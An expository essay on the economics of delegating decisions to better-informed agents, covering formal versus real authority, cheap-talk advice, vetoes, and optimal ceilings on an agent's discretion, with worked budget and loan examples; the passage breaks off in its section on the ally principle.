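# Formal and Real Authority: When to Delegate Decisions to a Better-Informed Agent

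## The right to decide and the power to decide

Delegation transfers a decision from the person entitled to make it to someone who knows more about the matter. This is difficult because the better-informed person usually wants something a little different. A minister who relies on officials, or a board that relies on managers, answers for the result but understands the options less well than they do. Economists analyse such cases by distinguishing formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision or to overrule someone else's. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the right.

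### A board and its manager

Suppose a company's board of directors must choose among three sites for a factory. One site would earn the company 10 million, one would earn nothing, and one would lose 40 million. The directors don't know which site is which, but a manager who has spent months on the question does. The manager privately prefers one site, perhaps because it would mean a larger staff, and recommends that one. It is never the loss-making site, which would ruin the manager too. From experience, the directors think there is a 60 per cent chance that the manager's favourite is also the most profitable site.

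The board can compare its options by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Picking a site blind gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, so the expected value is (10 + 0 − 40) / 3, a loss of 10 million. Building nothing gives zero. Approving the recommendation gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 million. So the board approves it, knowing there is a 40% chance that the site is the wrong one.

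The board here is the principal, the party who starts with the right to decide and bears the result. The manager is the agent, who has or can obtain better information and whose preferences differ from the principal's. The board has formal authority, but the manager has real authority because the board knows too little to choose better and so approves the proposal. This is called rubber-stamping. The board can expect 4 million less than the best site would earn. That difference is its loss of control, the cost to the principal of a choice that follows the agent's preferences.

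The figures are invented, but the structure is the simplest case of the model that *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds around this distinction. In the paper's examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Outside members of a thesis jury who took no interest in the thesis before it arrived usually have to accept it. "Principal" and "agent" are therefore roles in a particular decision, and a board that is the principal to its executives is an agent to its shareholders.

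Delegation, in the strict sense economists use, gives the agent the right to decide, in full or within limits, so that the principal cannot overrule a permitted choice. A board that rubber-stamps proposals has not delegated in this sense, because it can still say no, and it will if a director happens to visit the sites and learns the truth. In Aghion and Tirole's model, where each side learns either everything about the projects or nothing, the right to decide changes the choice only when both sides are informed. The holder's favourite project then goes ahead. If only one side is informed, its favourite goes ahead whoever holds the right, because the other side knows of no better project. If neither side is informed, nothing gets built.

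Both sides can anticipate this difference. A manager who expects the board to overrule whenever it is informed has less reason to spend months studying the sites. Economists call the effort an agent puts into finding out which choice is good "initiative". A principal who keeps the right to overrule may weaken that initiative and end up with an agent who knows less.

The distinction also makes it hard to tell from the outside who really decides. A board that has not overruled its manager in years may know too little to object, may agree with the manager, or may have frightened the manager into proposing only what the board already likes. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, correcting for this self-censorship, and looking at whose favour people inside the organisation seek. They distinguish rubber-stamping from the case of a superior who knows better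 but chooses to give up authority over a minor matter.

### Where the distinction comes from

The idea that people nominally in charge may not be in control is older than the models. In *Bureaucracy*, written in the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber wrote that a political master facing trained officials is in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a monarch, an elected president, a parliament or the people voting in referendums. In his account, the officials' power came from knowledge, and they increased that power by keeping what they knew secret. It did not come from property, since a bureaucracy concentrates equipment and funds in the hands of whoever heads it. Weber also did not think that being indispensable was enough to give anyone power, because slaves would then have held power in every economy that depended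 on their labour.

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon (1951) gave the first precise treatment of formal authority in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*. He defined a boss as having authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does. The boss may choose only from a set of actions that Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". Simon compared this employment contract with a sales contract, which fixes the goods in advance. In *The Empirical Implications of the Grossman-Hart Model*, the economist Bentley MacLeod (2014) explains that planning for every event is expensive and deciding later can be cheaper, but a boss who decides later may ignore how unpleasant the task is for the worker. The remedy is to limit the boss's choice. In Simon's account the worker sets these limits. Most later models have the same structure, except that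 the boss sets limits for the worker.

*Authority inside the firm* (Baudry and Tinel, 2004) reviews a dispute over why workers obey their employers. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz claimed that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a shopper has over a grocer, since both the employer and the shopper can only take their business elsewhere. One reply is based on property. When the relationship ends, the employer keeps the machines and the employee leaves with only their skills, while an independent contractor leaves with some equipment too. Another reply is based on law, since courts recognise an employee's duty to follow reasonable orders and let an employer recover damages for disloyalty. Baudry and Tinel conclude that authority comes in degrees. This seems right, and it is a useful caution about the models, most of which assume that one side has the right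 to decide and the other does not.

The property argument comes from Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They argue that no contract can cover every case, so someone must hold the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. They call this a residual right of control and attach it to ownership. For example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, and the contract has no provision for a second run. If news then arrives that makes a second run profitable, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

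In Grossman and Hart's model, the two firms would then strike a new bargain and print the books anyway, because both sides know all the relevant facts by that point. Ownership still matters because it determines who gets the larger share of the gain, and therefore how much each side was willing to invest beforehand. Grossman and Hart add that an owner cannot promise to interfere only when it helps. A residual right covers exactly the situations that nobody could describe in advance, so nobody can write that promise into a contract.

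Aghion and Tirole kept the assumption that contracts are incomplete but dropped the assumption that both sides know the same things. Their model can therefore include both Weber's expert official and Grossman and Hart's owner. In it, the right to decide affects who makes the effort to become informed, which in turn affects who actually decides.

### Why the models leave out pay

The board could address this problem with money. If the larger staff is worth 50,000 to the manager, the board could pay a bonus of slightly more than 50,000 whenever the new factory earns its 10 million. The manager would then recommend the profitable site, and it would hardly matter who held the right to decide. The board could also tie pay to the recommendation itself, for instance by deducting enough for each extra million of budget requested that the manager would not gain by asking for too much.

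Most models of delegation rule this out by assumption, for various reasons. The agent's gain may be a private benefit, such as status, experience or an easier job, which Hart and Holmstrom (2008), in *A Theory of Firm Scope*, treat as non-transferable. The principal's gain may be impossible to prove in court, so that no enforceable bonus can depend on it. The agent may have no money to pay a fine. Aghion and Tirole assume, for simplicity, that the agent is so averse to income risk that only a constant wage makes sense, and note that a gain no contract can refer to would lead to the same result. Helmut Bester, in *Externalities and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, concludes that where money cannot make the decision-maker take account of the effects on everyone else, the remaining tool is the choice of who decides. In Bester's illustration, the principal keeps the large projects and delegates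 the small ones.

Without using pay as an incentive, the principal can still choose who decides and limit that person's options. But leaving out pay restricts where the models apply. When Aghion and Tirole allow it, a large enough bonus makes the agent always recommend the principal's preferred project instead of its own. A smaller bonus leaves the disagreement in place but increases the agent's real authority, because the agent works harder to find a project and the principal has less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole connect this with the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. Head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good performance was harder to define. The first question when considering delegation is therefore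 whether the result can be measured well enough to pay for. If it can, a bonus may do more than any rule about who decides.

### Two ways of describing disagreement

An exact model of delegation needs a measure of how much the principal's and agent's interests differ. Economists use two such measures, which suit different kinds of decisions.

The first model represents the decision as a point on a line, such as the size of a budget. Let θ (theta) be the right amount given facts that only the agent knows. The principal wants a budget of θ, while the agent wants θ + d, where d is a fixed bias. If the bias is 2 million, the agent always wants 2 million more than the right amount, whether that amount is 5 million or 50 million. In the basic version, the principal knows d but not θ.

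These models usually measure harm by quadratic loss. If the decision is y, the principal loses (y − θ)², so misses of 1, 2 and 3 give losses of 1, 4 and 9, and large errors count far more than small ones. An agent who always overshoots by 2 gives the principal a loss of 4 each time. A principal who guesses, and is exactly right half the time and overshoots by 4 the other half, also misses by 2 on average, but the average loss is (0 + 16) / 2 = 8. In general, the average loss equals the square of the average miss plus the variance, a measure of how much the misses scatter. Much of the case for delegation in these models comes from this rule, because a biased expert's misses vary less than those of a principal who guesses. Quadratic loss is used partly because it keeps the algebra short. It fits badly where small errors do no harm and harm begins abruptly at some threshold.

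The second measure, congruence, is for choices that do not line up on a scale, such as which product to develop or which of three sites to build on. It is the share of one's best payoff that one expects when the other party's favourite project goes ahead, written α for the principal and β for the agent. In the factory example α is 0.6, because the board expects 6 million from the manager's favourite and 10 million from its own. The two numbers can differ, since an agent may lose a great deal when the principal's favourite goes ahead while the principal loses little from the agent's. Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2014), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, use a simpler version with a single number, the probability that both sides prefer the same project. A higher α means less disagreement, whereas a higher d means more.

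The line model suits questions about limits. When the agent is always biased in the same direction, a budget ceiling limits the effect of that bias and leaves the agent free to choose below it. A ceiling has no meaning for an unordered list of projects. The list model suits questions about effort and attention, because nobody knows at the start which project is which and someone has to find out. The basic line model doesn't address the agent's initiative, because it assumes the agent already knows θ. MacLeod draws a similar distinction between Aghion and Tirole's work on how information and delegation affect effort and the economist Wouter Dessein's 2002 work on how they affect the quality of the decision.

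The basic forms of both descriptions leave out incompetence. In them, an informed agent reads the facts correctly, and the principal has to worry only about what the agent wants. Real agents also make honest mistakes, so a principal who doubts an agent's judgement has another reason for caution, which neither d nor α measures.

### The questions to answer, in order

1. Should the principal decide alone, ask the agent for advice, or hand the decision over? Advice in these models is usually cheap talk: it costs nothing to give, nobody can verify it, and it binds nobody. An agent with a bias has every reason to shade it.

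2. If the agent is to decide, what may it choose? The set of choices it may make without approval is its discretion. A common form on a line is interval delegation, which permits anything between a floor and a ceiling and goes back to a model by the economist Bengt Holmström. The ally principle, the claim that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion, is an answer to this question.

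3. How closely should the principal look into the agent's work, given that looking reduces the loss of control and can also reduce initiative?

4. Will the agent believe a promise not to overrule it? The owner of a company can often take back a right as easily as they gave it.

5. Should one agent have the whole decision, or should the principal divide it among several?

6. What limits make sense when the principal does not know what the agent wants, so that d or α is itself a guess?

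7. Do people given these choices in experiments behave as the models predict, and do the same answers hold when the agent is an AI system?

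## Choosing between deciding alone, asking for advice and handing over the decision

Suppose a finance director must set a department's budget between zero and 20 million, and considers every amount in that range equally likely to be the right one. The department head knows the right amount but always wants 2 million more than that. The director can pick a figure alone, ask the department head for advice before picking, or let the department head choose.

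Rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1 simplifies the arithmetic. The right decision θ is then equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the bias d is 2/20, or 0.1. The director's loss is the square of the difference between the decision made and θ. Economists have used this setting since the 1970s because the expected loss from each option has a short formula. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies it to financial advisers who earn a commission on whatever their clients invest and therefore want them to invest a little too much.

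### Deciding alone or handing over

A director who decides alone should choose the middle of the range, 10 million. If the range is scaled to a width of 1, the average squared miss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root of this is about 0.29, so the typical miss is about 29% of the range, or 5.8 million.

A director who hands over the decision always gets θ + d, so the budget is always 2 million too high. The loss is d², which is 0.01 here.

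Handing over therefore beats deciding alone whenever d² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.289, or 5.8 million in this example. That is also the director's typical miss. For other distributions too, with quadratic losses, a principal choosing between these two options should hand over if the agent's bias is smaller than the principal's own typical error. If the director already knew that the right budget lay between 8 and 12 million, deciding alone would be better than handing over to the same department head. Picking 10 million would typically miss by about 1.2 million, while the department head would still overshoot by 2 million.

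### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

A director who asks for advice keeps the decision but may not hear the facts, because the department head has a reason to inflate any report the director will believe. If the right budget is 9 million but the department head wants 11 million, they can get it by reporting 11 million. If the director expects this and subtracts 2 million from every report, the department head does better by adding 4 million. However much the director subtracts, the department head still has a reason to inflate a precise report.

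Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can still get through. In their model, the adviser divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.)

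The simplest case has two messages, "low" and "high". Suppose the department head says "low" when the right budget is under 6 million and "high" when it is over 6 million. On hearing "low", the director sets the budget at 3 million, the middle of the low interval. On hearing "high", the director sets it at 13 million. Now consider what the department head wants to say:

- If the right budget is 5 million, the department head wants 7 million. That is closer to 3 than to 13, so "low" is the better message, and it is also true.
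- If the right budget is 7 million, the department head wants 9 million. That is closer to 13, so they say "high", which is true as well.
- If the right budget is exactly 6 million, the department head wants 8 million, which is equally far from 3 and 13.

Broad categories keep the department head honest. Moving from "low" to "high" adds 10 million to the budget, which is usually too much for a department head who wants only 2 million extra. If the director asked for the answer to the nearest 2 million, the department head would no longer report honestly, because they could always get what they wanted by moving up one category.

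At any cut point x, the agent is indifferent between the two neighboring decisions, so the decision he wants, x + d, must lie halfway between them. If the interval below x has width w and the interval above has width w′, those decisions are x − w/2 and x + w′/2. The halfway point is x + (w′ − w)/4, so w′ = w + 4d. Each interval must therefore be wider than the one before it by four times the bias. With two intervals and d = 0.1, the widths are 0.3 and 0.7, which puts the cut point at 6 million.

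This also limits the number of messages. Even if the first interval has almost no width, N intervals need a total width of at least 4d(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 2N(N − 1)d. The total width is 1, so the largest possible N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)d < 1.

An interval of width w adds w³/12 to the expected loss, because the truth falls in it with probability w and the average squared miss inside it is w²/12. With two messages and d = 0.1, the loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. Adding up N intervals gives the general formula:

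expected loss with advice = 1/(12N²) + d²(N² − 1)/3

The first part is what the principal would lose if all N intervals were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss because the actual widths differ. In the budget example, most of the loss comes from the wide "high" interval, where the director sets 13 million for needs that range from 6 to 20 million.

This formula favors advice because it is based on the most informative equilibrium possible. There is always another equilibrium in which the director ignores the department head, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful.

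### The three options compared

| Bias d | Messages N | Decide alone | Ask for advice | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Handing over the decision has the lowest loss in every row except the last. Ottaviani shows that in this setting it beats asking for advice whenever advice conveys any information. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the agent can't give any credible advice, but between 0.25 and 0.289 the principal should still let the agent decide rather than decide alone.

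The loss from advice is largest relative to the loss from handing over the decision when the two sides nearly agree. For a small bias d, the loss from advice is roughly d/3, while the loss from handing over is d². At a bias of 0.01, these are about 0.0033 and 0.0001, so the loss from advice is about 33 times as large. This is because even a slight bias rules out precise reports, whereas a slight overshoot in the decision does very little harm under quadratic loss.

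The agent also prefers to make the decision. When the agent only gives advice, the principal corrects for the agent's bias, so the budget is right on average and the agent gains nothing from wanting a larger one. The vagueness of the advice hurts both the principal and the agent.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, extends the comparison beyond this example and finds that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Whether a bias of 2 million is too large for delegation therefore depends on how badly the principal would guess without help.

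### Giving the decision to someone in between

When the principal's and agent's preferences differ widely, the principal may do better by giving the decision to a third person whose preferences lie between theirs. Dessein's 2000 working paper explains that an intermediary limits the loss of control while preserving enough communication. The intermediary's preferences are closer to the agent's than the principal's are, so the agent can tell the intermediary more.

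Suppose the department head's bias is 6 million, or 0.3 of the range. In the table, the director should decide alone in this case and lose 0.083. If the director instead gives the decision to a divisional manager who wants 3 million too much, the department head wants only 3 million more than the person deciding, so two messages become credible again. The director's loss is then the manager's own bias squared (0.15², or 0.023) plus the loss from advice at a bias of 0.15 (0.043). This adds up to 0.066, less than the loss from any of the three direct options.

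An intermediary doesn't help when the bias is small. At d = 0.1, the loss is 0.018 with a manager whose preferences are halfway between the principal's and the agent's, compared with 0.010 from handing the decision directly to the agent. The formulas imply that no intermediary does better than a direct handover when the bias is below 1/6 of the range. Even at d = 0.2, the best intermediary lowers the loss only from 0.040 to 0.038. The calculation also assumes that the principal can find someone with the right degree of bias, which may be the harder part in practice.

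### Why keeping a veto usually hurts

A director who keeps a veto can accept the figure the department head proposes or fall back on a default, such as last year's budget, but cannot amend the proposal. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than handing over the decision outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Suppose last year's budget was 8 million and the right amount this year is 9 million. The department head would like 11 million. A director who knew the right amount would reject that, because 11 million is 2 million off and 8 million is only 1 million off. So the department head asks for 12 million, and does so whenever the right amount is between 8 and 12 million. The director can infer only that the right amount is 10 million on average. Since 12 million is then no worse than 8 million, the director approves it. When the right amount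 is between 12 and 14 million, the department head asks for 16 million.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, prove that this pattern conveys more information than any other possible in the veto game. When the default is somewhere in the middle of the range, the principal's expected loss is d² + (4/3)d³. At d = 0.1 this is 0.0113, against 0.0100 without the veto. Budgets are still 2 million too high on average, so the veto adds scatter without reducing the bias. The extra loss is small, though, and a principal with a veto does much better than one who only takes advice. Lubensky and Schmidbauer also describe a less informative pattern in which the principal does exactly as well as by handing over the decision.

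The same paper applies the model to medicine, where a patient can refuse a treatment but can't prescribe a different one. A doctor with a financial interest in treating harms the patient by treating too much and by misreporting the diagnosis so that the patient won't refuse. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that the misreporting can do more harm than the overtreatment. In that case, studies that measure only the amount of treatment would substantially understate the harm caused by the doctor's incentives.

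The result against vetoes depends on the default and on how often that default would be a good choice. Marino (2007) finds in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* that a veto does better than delegation if it stops the agent from proposing low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer get a similar reversal in their model by changing the probabilities. If the right budget is nearly always between 6 and 8 million, a director who can insist on last year's 8 million does better than one who lets the department head take up to 10 million.

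A principal who can also design the default has much more power. Mylovanov (2004) shows that a veto with a well-chosen default can produce any outcome the agent's incentives allow, including the one the principal could get by setting the best ceiling in advance. Last year's budget will rarely be that default, because nobody chose it for this purpose.

### When the decision is yes or no

All these results concern decisions of degree, but many real decisions are between two options, such as whether a bank approves a loan or a journal editor accepts a paper. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) study this case and find that when the principal has no information of their own, informative advice leads to exactly the same decisions as delegation.

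In an example that fits their model, a good loan earns a bank 1 and a bad one loses it 2. A loan officer investigates each application and learns the probability that the loan is good, with every probability from 0 to 1 equally common. The bank wants to approve loans that are more than 2/3 likely to be good. The officer shares the bank's gains and losses but gets an additional benefit of 1 from each good loan, so the officer wants to approve any loan that is more than 1/2 likely to be good.

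If the bank hands over the decision, the officer approves every loan that is more than 50% likely to be good, and the bank earns 0.125 per application on average. If the bank asks for a recommendation, the officer recommends the same loans. The bank knows some of them fall below its own standard, but it approves them all because they are 75% likely to be good on average, and it again earns 0.125. Without the officer, it would refuse every application and earn nothing.

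The results differ from those in the budget case because a bank that hears "approve" can only approve or refuse, so it can't make a partial correction. A finance director who hears an inflated figure can cut it by 2 million, and the department head's response to that cut destroys information.

With a larger bias, the bank does better to keep the decision. If the officer's additional benefit is 5, the officer wants to approve any loan that is more than 25% likely to be good. The recommended loans are now only 62.5% likely to be good on average, so the bank ignores the recommendations and earns zero. It would have lost 0.094 per application if it had handed over the decision. In this model, keeping the right to decide never leaves the principal worse off, and it protects against a strongly biased agent.

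The case for advice is stronger when the principal also has relevant information. Garfagnini and colleagues find that a principal with private information does strictly better by taking a recommendation than by looking at that information first and then deciding whether to delegate. The principal can follow the recommendation when their own evidence is mixed and override it when that evidence is strong. Advice also works better than a rule requiring both sides to agree, because an agent whose "yes" takes effect only if the principal also votes yes has less reason to be careful.

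### When the expert chooses what to learn

Advice can also do better than delegation on matters of degree, if the expert has not yet done the research. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2018) consider an expert who can study what would be best for the principal and what would be best for the expert. The two are positively correlated. The principal and the expert agree on what to do if there is no news, and disagree only about how to respond to news. An example is a consultant who cares more than the client about short-term results. Learning is free, and the principal can see what the expert studies but not what the expert finds.

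An expert who holds the right to decide learns exactly which action they prefer and takes it. If the expert can only advise, the principal will discount advice based on that research, so the expert may do better by learning exactly what is best for the principal while staying partly ignorant of which action they themselves prefer. The expert still recommends the action that looks best for themselves, and a principal who saw all the research would choose differently. But the principal sees only the recommendation, and if the expert is ignorant to the right degree, the recommended action is also the principal's best estimate of their own ideal. The principal therefore follows it in full, and the expert has no reason to distort it.

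Taking advice from an expert who has studied in this way can halve the principal's loss compared with handing over the decision. Let ρ be the correlation between the principal's and the expert's ideal actions, and let the loss from doing nothing be 1. The principal loses 2(1 − ρ) by handing over the decision, which is the average squared distance between the two ideals, and 1 − ρ by taking advice. At a correlation of 0.8, these losses are 0.4 and 0.2.

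The result depends on two conditions. First, biased advice must be ineffective enough that the expert wants to avoid giving it. According to Deimen and Szalay, this happens when extreme disagreements are fairly likely, for example because investment returns have a high chance of very large gains or losses. Second, the principal must be able to observe what the expert studies. Deimen and Szalay give the example of a firm that can monitor which files an in-house consultant requests. If the research were secret, the expert would have no incentive to change it, and the advice would be poor.

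They also discuss a 2016 model by Argenziano and colleagues in which the expert chooses how much to learn about a single question. There too the expert learns more when giving advice than when deciding, partly because the principal may stop listening to an expert who has not done the work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the principal's right to overrule discourages effort, because the principal can find out the answer independently and then has no use for the agent's work. A principal with no other source of information can keep the final decision without discouraging the agent in that way.

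### Telling which case applies

Dessein's result fits best when the decision is a matter of degree, the agent already knows the facts, and the principal knows little about them but has a fair idea of the agent's bias. One example might be a regional manager setting local prices. The principal should then compare the agent's bias with their own typical error, and hand over the decision if the bias is clearly smaller.

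A principal has less reason to give up the right to decide when the question is whether to approve a fixed project, especially if the principal has independent evidence. But if the applicant chooses the sum and a committee can only vote yes or no, the committee is in the same position as the finance director with a veto, and it should expect applicants to choose sums with the vote in mind.

The basic comparison leaves out a reason to ask for advice. It applies when the expert still has to do the research and the principal can see what the expert looks into.

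Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, list other circumstances in which advice may work better than delegation. The agent's interests may conflict with the principal's only in some situations, or the agent may know only part of what matters or dislike lying. They note that organisations often keep decisions at the centre, which suggests to them that the theoretical case for delegation is not decisive. That seems fair, although managers may also keep decisions for worse reasons, such as enjoying control.

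### When the bias is larger than the principal thinks

The formulas assume the principal knows d. Suppose the finance director believes the department head's bias is 2 million and hands over the decision, but the true bias is 6 million. The director expects a loss of 0.010 but gets 0.090, slightly worse than the 0.083 from deciding alone. If the true bias is 10 million, the loss is 0.25. The loss grows with the square of the bias and has no upper limit.

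The same mistake causes a smaller loss if the director only asks for advice. The director still responds to "low" with 3 million and to "high" with 13 million. A department head with a bias of 6 million says "high" whenever the right amount is above 2 million, and the loss is 0.071. With a bias of 10 million, the department head always says "high" and gets 13 million, and the loss is 0.106. A principal who is unsure about the bias therefore has a reason to keep the decision, or to cap what the agent may choose, even when their best estimate of the bias favours a full handover.

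Too much suspicion also increases the director's loss. A director who believes the bias is 6 million when it is 2 million will decide alone and lose 0.083, rather than the 0.010 they would have lost by handing over the decision.

Biased advice does the most harm to people who take it literally. Ottaviani considers an adviser who can't tell which clients are naive and which correct for the exaggeration. In one equilibrium, the adviser inflates every report by d/(1 − p), where d is the adviser's bias and p is the share of sophisticated clients. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser adds 0.2 if half the clients are sophisticated and 0.5 if four in five are. The sophisticated clients subtract the right amount and learn the exact truth. In the second case, the naive clients lose 0.25, three times what they would lose by guessing.

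A principal who later learns what the right decision was can check the estimate of the agent's bias. If the agent made the decisions, the bias is the average gap between the agent's choices and the right ones. If the agent only gave advice, a principal who judged the bias correctly should be right on average, so budgets that are repeatedly too generous are a sign that the bias is larger than the principal assumed.

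## Setting limits on what the agent may choose

A principal who delegates a decision can still rule out some of the choices. For instance, the finance director can let the department head choose the budget but set a ceiling. If the department head always wants 2 million more than the right amount, the best ceiling is 18 million out of a possible 20, and it helps only a little. If the department head wants 6 million more, the best ceiling is 14 million. In that case, delegating without a ceiling would do worse than the director's own guess, but with the ceiling it does much better.

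### Holmström's problem

Bengt Holmström posed the general problem in 1977 and published it in 1984 as *On the Theory of Delegation*. The principal commits to a set of permitted decisions. The agent, who knows the facts, picks the one they like best, and the principal has to accept it.

Any rule that attaches one definite decision to each report from the agent gives the same result as a list of permitted decisions. Suppose the director asks the department head to report the right budget, then sets the budget at the reported figure minus 2 million, up to a maximum of 18 million. The department head would inflate the report to cancel the subtraction, just as when giving advice. Every budget up to 18 million is available for some report, so the department head ends up with the same budget as if the director had allowed any choice up to 18 million. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2022),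 in *Simple Delegated Choice*, call this the taxation principle.

It does not cover rules that involve chance. The director could answer high reports with a coin toss between two budgets, which might deter a department head who dislikes risk and does not need the money. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that this never helps the director when θ is uniform and losses are quadratic. The coin toss makes exaggeration less attractive, but the added variation in the budget harms the director more than the more honest reports help.

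The director might also like the department head to always take 1 million too much instead of 2 million, but no list can achieve this. If the list includes an unbroken range of budgets, the department head takes their favourite within it. Martimort and Semenov (2006), in *Continuity in Mechanism Design without Transfers*, give a short proof that, in general, the agent gets exactly what they want wherever the decision rises smoothly with the facts, and that everywhere else the decision stays fixed or jumps. The principal therefore has to choose where to let the agent have their preferred decision and where to stop responding to the agent's information.

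### The best ceiling

Moving the ceiling changes the budget only when the department head would otherwise go above it. In all those cases the department head chooses the ceiling, so the director is in effect choosing one figure for the whole group. Under quadratic loss, the best figure is the average of the right amounts in that group. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a version of this rule that also covers other distributions and some other loss functions. In their version, the ceiling should be the decision the principal would prefer knowing only that the ceiling binds.

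Let c be the ceiling, with the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as before. The department head wants θ + d, so the ceiling binds whenever θ is above c − d. In those cases θ is equally likely to be anywhere from c − d to 1, so its average is (c − d + 1)/2. Setting that equal to c gives c = 1 − d.

With a bias of 2 million, the ceiling is 18 million and binds when the right amount is above 16 million. The budget is then anywhere from nearly 2 million too high, when the right amount is just over 16 million, to 2 million too low, when it is 20 million. These errors average out to zero. A ceiling of 19 million would be too high, because it would bind when the right amount is above 17 million, and the right amount in those cases averages 18.5 million.

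The loss follows from the same picture. The ceiling binds in a share 2d of cases, and there the errors are spread evenly between d too high and d too low, which gives an average squared miss of d²/3. In all other cases the director loses d², as with an unlimited grant. So:

expected loss with the best ceiling = (1 − 2d)d² + 2d × d²/3 = d² − (4/3)d³

| Bias d | Best ceiling | How often it binds | Loss with ceiling | Loss without ceiling |
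|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 million | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 16 million | 40% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 14 million | 60% | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 12 million | 80% | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 10 million | 100% | 0.083 | 0.250 |

At a bias of 0.3, delegating without a limit is worse for the director than deciding alone, but delegating with a cap reduces the loss by about a third compared with deciding alone. It also does better than giving the decision to a divisional manager with half the department head's bias, which led to a loss of 0.066. With a cap, delegation is better than deciding alone until the bias reaches 10 million, rather than 5.8 million. At a bias of 10 million, the cap is at the middle of the range and the department head always chooses it, so the result is the same as if the director had decided alone. Goltsman and colleagues show that above this bias, nothing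 the department head reports is useful to the director.

This works only if the director keeps to the bargain. A department head who picks 11 million reveals that 9 million would be enough, and the director will be tempted to cut the budget. The director has no such temptation at the ceiling. A department head who picks 18 million reveals only that the right amount is between 16 and 20 million, and the director, knowing only that, would also choose 18 million.

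### When to forbid something in the middle

A ceiling alone is a case of interval delegation. Sometimes the principal does better by also forbidding a range of choices in the middle.

Suppose a department head has a bias of 2 million, and the director bans every budget between 8 and 12 million. The ban affects the department head's choice when the right amount is between 6 and 10 million. If the right amount is between 6 and 8 million, the department head wants between 8 and 10 million and settles for 8 million, so the average squared miss (in millions) falls from 4 to 1.3. If the right amount is between 8 and 10 million, the department head chooses 12 million, and the average squared miss rises from 4 to 9.3. The increase is exactly twice the decrease, so the ban helps the director overall only if right amounts between 6 and 8 million are more than twice as common as those between 8 and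 10 million.

So a gap can help when large needs are much rarer than slightly smaller ones. Martimort and Semenov give a condition that rules this out. Their agent wants less than the principal does, so the limit in their model is a floor. For an agent who wants more, the condition is that the likelihood of each value of θ must not fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/d as θ rises. With a bias of 2 million, no gap can help as long as the likelihood drops by no more than about 39% with each extra million. With a bias of 6 million, the largest allowable drop is about 15%. A further condition on the shape of the distribution, log-concavity, ensures a single best cut-off.

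A bias that changes with the facts can also justify a gap. For example, a cautious department head may like to stay near 10 million, moving only 0.2 million away from it for every million by which the right amount differs. If the right amount can be anything from 0 to 20 million, an unrestricted department head chooses between 8 and 12 million, and the director's loss is 0.053. If the director permits only 5 million and 15 million, the department head takes 5 million whenever the right amount is below 10 million and 15 million whenever it is above, and the loss falls to 0.021. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied such biases and found that the best rule has a jump when the two sides disagree enough. As Ball and Gao describe the result, an interval is best when the bias is not very sensitive to the facts, and a list of two decisions is best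 when it is sensitive enough.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the analysis to more general preferences and distributions. They find that letting the agent choose from an interval is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. This fits the condition on likelihoods, because the likelihoods can fall more steeply when the bias is smaller.

In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) give a legal example of a gap in the agent's permitted choices. Juries are widely thought to prefer some verdict to none, so they may compromise on a lesser charge when the evidence for murder is unclear. A judge can instruct them not to convict of manslaughter unless they agree that manslaughter took place. This removes manslaughter as a compromise, so the jury acquits unless the evidence proves some charge.

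A principal needs to know a lot to place a gap well. In the budget example, if right amounts were equally common in the two halves, the ban would raise the average squared miss from 4 to 5.3 in the cases it affects. I expect a plain ceiling to be safer for most principals who have only a rough idea of the agent's needs.

### Whether a closer ally should get more freedom

In Holmström's setting, an agent with a bias of 2 million gets a ceiling of 18 million, and an agent with a bias of 4 million gets a ceiling of 16 million. The less biased agent gets more discretion, as the ally principle predicts.

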